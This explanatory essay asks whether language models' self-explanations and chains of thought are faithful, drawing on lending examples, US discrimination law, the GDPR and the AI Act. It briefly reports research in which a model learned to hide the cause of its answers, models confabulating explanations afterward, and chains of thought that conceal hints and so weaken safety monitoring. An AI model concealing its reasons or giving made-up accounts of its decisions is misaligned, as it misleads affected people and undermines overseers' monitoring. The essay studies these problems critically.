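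Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their loan officers make unrelated mistakes, all three will refuse about one good applicant in 8,000. If the lenders use the same model, they will all refuse one in 20. Real officers share some prejudices, so the difference would be smaller, but a shared fault still leaves the applicants it affects without another lender to try. It also makes an investigation more worthwhile, because one investigation can lead to a correction for everybody.

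Models are also much easier to test than people. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a double standard could be justified if AI had greater potential for transparency than people, but wrote in 2018 that they knew of nobody who had argued that it did. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued this. They say we should make important decisions as transparent as we reasonably can, so if we can make AI more transparent than people, we should. They add that people's right to privacy may protect them from intrusive inspection.

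The main advantage of a model is that a lender can rerun it with one detail of an application changed. *Agentic World Analysis* defends relying on models by pointing out that their outputs are more reproducible than expert groups' decisions. That reproducibility is also a reason to expect more of models' explanations, because it makes their decisions easier to check. The explanation need not be longer, since the lender could give the applicant the same two sentences a loan officer would, after testing whether they were true.

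Testing is also better than asking the model about its decision later. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have chosen a number. If the model says 7 when the user asks what the number was, this doesn't show that it had chosen any number before the question. A model may likewise make up its explanation of a choice once the choice is in the text. A lender would therefore need to keep the original input and the exact version of the model to test a decision afterward.

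Accountability supports a different standard more than a stricter one. Employers can dismiss people who decide badly, and courts can fine them, but neither can punish a model. Zerilli and colleagues think this is no reason to ask more of AI, because we only need such penalties to stop people from acting on bad motives, which machines don't have. But Ferreira and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can learn to hide the cause of its answers without any motive. The companies that train and use models do have motives, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for checking their models' output.

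Finally, developers can train models to explain themselves better, which makes poor explanations harder to excuse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that eleven models acknowledged influences from their context only 20.7% of the time by default, but 100% when told to. It concludes that they can report influences but don't by default. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, denied that an item's position had affected their choice even when an interviewer asked. However, a model could also score 100% by mentioning everything in its context.

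Training models to give more faithful explanations has had mixed results. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a training method that made models' reasoning more useful for predicting their answers and detecting hidden influences. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, found no consistent improvement in how well observers could use a model's explanations to predict its behaviour. Training made the explanations more confident and specific, but they were often wrong. They helped weaker AI observers but misled stronger ones, which made better predictions from the transcript alone. A developer who has trained a model to explain itself should still have to test its explanations on new cases.

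## What can be demanded of an AI explanation today?

When a person's reasons matter, institutions usually check her account of them against records, her other decisions and her treatment of similar cases. Barez and colleagues point out that people often rely on a model's chain of thought without any comparable check.

### How US courts test an employer's reason

US courts use a check like this when a job applicant accuses an employer of discrimination and the employer says it had another reason for rejecting him. It comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, had applied to an aircraft manufacturer that had previously laid him off. The company rejected him, citing his part in a protest that had blocked the roads to its plant. The Court set out three steps:

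1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job he was qualified for, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason for rejecting him.
3. The applicant can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it isn't the real one.

At the third step, the Court said, it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. Figures on how many minority workers the company employed might also help. (Green lost when his case went back to the lower courts.)

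This kind of comparison can expose a confabulated reason as well as a lie. Suppose a manager sincerely says that she rejected a black applicant because he had no degree, but she hired three white applicants without degrees for the same job. The missing degree can't be the whole explanation. She might still win in court, because judges use the test to look for deliberate discrimination, and some define a pretext as a lie.

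An employer's stated reason for a decision is hard to test by comparing applicants, because real applicants differ in many ways at once and a small employer may never have had a similar case. A lender that uses a model can test a stated reason more easily by creating an application that is identical except for one detail. But in both cases, disproving the stated reason doesn't establish the real one. A jury that disbelieves an employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to, and a lender that finds that income made no difference still has to find out what did.

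### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. For years it was unclear how much this required. The leading ruling is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

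The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and refused to say more on the grounds that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her showed that her credit was very good, so the explanation was both vague and inconsistent with the refusal.

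A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert listed the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. So that CK could check this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list is similar to the evidence about white workers in Green's case, since it would show whether the company had treated other people as it said it had treated her.

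The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. The Court answered that CK was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract differed from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

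The words "actually applied" rule out a justification that merely sounds good, so the explanation has to be faithful. It also has to be usable, because the Court says the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. It doesn't have to show that the decision was right, so a company could comply by accurately describing a foolish rule, which the customer could then object to.

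The Court's suggestion about different data would work well for the first lender's model, which refuses everyone with a flagged postcode and nobody else. An applicant who also had a low income and late payments would learn that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, but not by fixing the other two problems. She could not have learned this from the loan officer's explanation.

But a company can choose which changes to mention. Suppose another lender gives 2 points for a low income and 2 for a flagged postcode, and refuses anyone with 4. An applicant with both would have got the loan if either had been different. If the lender told her only that she would have got it with a higher income, that would be true, and she could act on it, but it would hide the effect of her postcode. The lender would probably still be breaking the law, because the Court also says people must be able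 to understand which of their data the company used.

The Vienna court had asked whether the explanation must contain enough for CK to check that it was true. The Court of Justice did not say that it must, but said that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A regulator could therefore examine the scoring rule even if the customer could not. In practice, the law requires a faithful explanation, but the person who receives it often has to trust that it is faithful.

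Under the ruling, complexity also doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A lender that uses a language model to make decisions could ask the model to explain itself and send the answer to the customer, but unless the lender had tested that explanation, it would have little basis for saying that the model had followed the procedure described.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes most uses of AI in hiring and education, as well as assessing people's credit. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She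 can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of "the main elements of the decision". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so somebody like CK would presumably rely on the GDPR instead.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and none of the listed exceptions covers Article 86. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, lists no change to Article 86. A company could argue that no system counts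 as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses and has its own start date.

Article 86 also says less than the GDPR ruling about whether the explanation must be faithful. An organisation can't explain the AI's role truthfully without describing what happened, for example whether the recruiter saw a score before reading the application. But "the main elements of the decision" could mean its causes or the grounds that support it. If it means the grounds, a recruiter could reject an applicant because of a low score and then write a letter about the applicant's lack of experience. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", so the applicant must at least be able to understand the letter. The Court of Justice may eventually interpret "meaningful" here as it did for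 the GDPR, which would rule out a letter like this.

### How much research relies on the chain of thought?

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as a faithful explanation without testing it. To estimate how often, Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. A program extracted each paper's main sections and any sentences about explanation or transparency, and GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels. Barez and colleagues told it to suppose that chains of thought were proven not to reflect what models compute, and to consider which of the paper's claims would then be false.

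GPT-4o classified 21.7% of the papers as making claims that would fail. In 18.6% of the papers, a research method depended on the chain of thought, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading it. In the other 3.1%, researchers relied on it for safety, such as to detect deception. Such claims appeared in 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots and vehicles, and 3 of 13 papers on law and finance, though this last sample is too small to show much.

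The 21.7% could be too high. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, GPT-4o's answer was within one level of theirs 80% of the time. GPT-4o counted 10 papers as relying on the chain of thought when the human annotator did not. If it counted about 22 of the 100, the same share as in the full set, nearly half of those were mistakes by the annotator's standard, and the true figure could be closer to 12%. It may also have missed some papers, which would raise the figure. Most of the disagreements were about papers that used chains of thought inside a method, perhaps as a training signal, but never claimed that the chains explained the model.

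Researchers whose main aim was to explain AI systems relied less on chains of thought. Of the 276 such papers that Barez and colleagues examined, 165 didn't use chain of thought, and only 20 used it as the explanation itself. The main survey stops in June 2025, and researchers may have become more careful since.

### Test it and publish the result

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers and developers should not treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further evidence. They should also test its faithfulness rigorously and publish the results next to any claim that it explains the model. In the meantime, people can keep using chains of thought to communicate and to monitor models.

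The right test depends on the suspected fault. To learn whether a hint or the order of the options swayed a model, a researcher can change the prompt. If a model silently corrects an error, a careful reader can notice that its steps contradict each other. A memorised shortcut is harder to find because the written steps may look coherent, so a researcher has to examine the model's internals. Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought actively misleading if it conceals a hint, but they think one that omits a shortcut can still be useful if other tests support it.

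None of these tests is conclusive. A model that always admits to using hints may still leave out other causes. Researchers can delete a written step and see whether the answer changes, but it may change because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write. Methods that examine a model's internals in detail are expensive and hard to use on large models. Barez and colleagues want explanations in critical fields always to come with test results, but they leave open which tests to use and how well a model has to do. A regulator would need to settle both questions before it could enforce such a rule.

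For some decisions, it may be better to use a model people can understand directly than to explain an opaque one afterwards. Barez and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument for doing this when the stakes are high. For example, a lender that decides with a points table can show the applicant her points. Making language models this easy to understand currently reduces their performance too much to be practical, but a lender may not need a language model to decide who gets a loan.

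Barez and colleagues also worry that developers could use their findings as an excuse. If everyone knows that a chain of thought may be unfaithful, a company could say that users should not have believed it. The researchers reply that companies can foresee a widely known risk, which is a reason to expect them to disclose and reduce it.

### Should we call them something else?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, proposes calling self-explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model predicts more text, just as it did to produce the answer. Sarkar argues that the model has no access to the internal activity that produced the answer, so it cannot report it.

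Sarkar wants chatbots that are asked to explain their answers to respond with a disclaimer such as "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". The chatbot could then offer arguments for and against its answer, clearly labelled as not an explanation. One reason is that users can be too trusting. Two New York lawyers submitted a legal brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that he could find it in legal databases.

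The warning is useful, but the word "incapable" goes too far. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could sometimes report a concept planted in its earlier internal state, and self-explanations can help observers predict what models will do. A more accurate disclaimer would be that the explanation may be wrong and nobody has checked it. The lawyers' mistake is a little different, because they were asking about a fact they could have looked up.

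Sarkar argues, more helpfully, that people often don't need to know how the model works. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mainly wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right. She can test an explanation of the formula by trying the formula on a few numbers, and it doesn't matter whether the model followed the same reasoning when writing it.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

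*From Plausible to Actionable* develops this idea into a proposal for evaluating self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them, as well as by whether they are plausible and faithful. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leave the choice to her. Researchers would then compare her accuracy, speed and harmful mistakes with those of doctors who had no explanation.

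The paper is not entirely consistent about how much faithfulness matters. It says that self-explanations can be "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", but later says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Each claim can be true for different uses. The doctor can check the evidence against her patient's test results, so she doesn't need to know whether it influenced the model. But a man who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what caused it. If the explanation is unfaithful, he may spend a year improving his income when the problem was his postcode.

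The paper also suggests using language models as translators. A separate method would first produce a faithful but technical explanation, and the model would put it into plain words. The paper warns that the model might omit or invent causes, so someone would have to check the translation against the original. A lender, for example, could rerun an application with a different postcode, find that the postcode was decisive, and then have a model write the letter.

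An engineer fixing a system needs a faithful explanation even more than the man with the loan does. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign, and reports in its chain of thought that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed this would look for a fault in how the car detects objects, when the fault was in how it classifies them. The engineers don't need the explanation to be short or easy for a passenger to understand.

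Monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour doesn't require a complete explanation, because a monitor can raise an alarm if the model reveals any part of a harmful plan. But a chain of thought that shows no sign of such a plan is weak evidence of safety, particularly as models learn to do more without writing it down. Someone learning from a model may not need to know how it works. A pupil needs a correct proof that she can follow, even if the model found the answer another way. Sarkar cites research suggesting that people judge arguments better when an AI frames its explanation as a question, so the most useful explanation for a pupil may not tell her the answer.

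The table matches each purpose with the explanation it needs and a check that would support relying on it.

| Purpose | Explanation needed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The data and rule that produced the decision, and the changes that would have reversed it, in plain words | Rerun the decision with those details changed, and let a regulator compare the stated rule with other people's results |
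| Debugging | A faithful account of the part of the process that failed, as technical as necessary | Change the suspected cause and see whether the fault disappears, including on new cases |
| Safety monitoring | Reasoning that reveals enough of a harmful plan to raise an alarm, even if it is incomplete | Set up cases of known misbehaviour, then count how many the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises |
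| Learning | A correct argument that the learner can follow, whether or not the model used it | Compare the argument with an independent source, and test the learner on new problems without the model |
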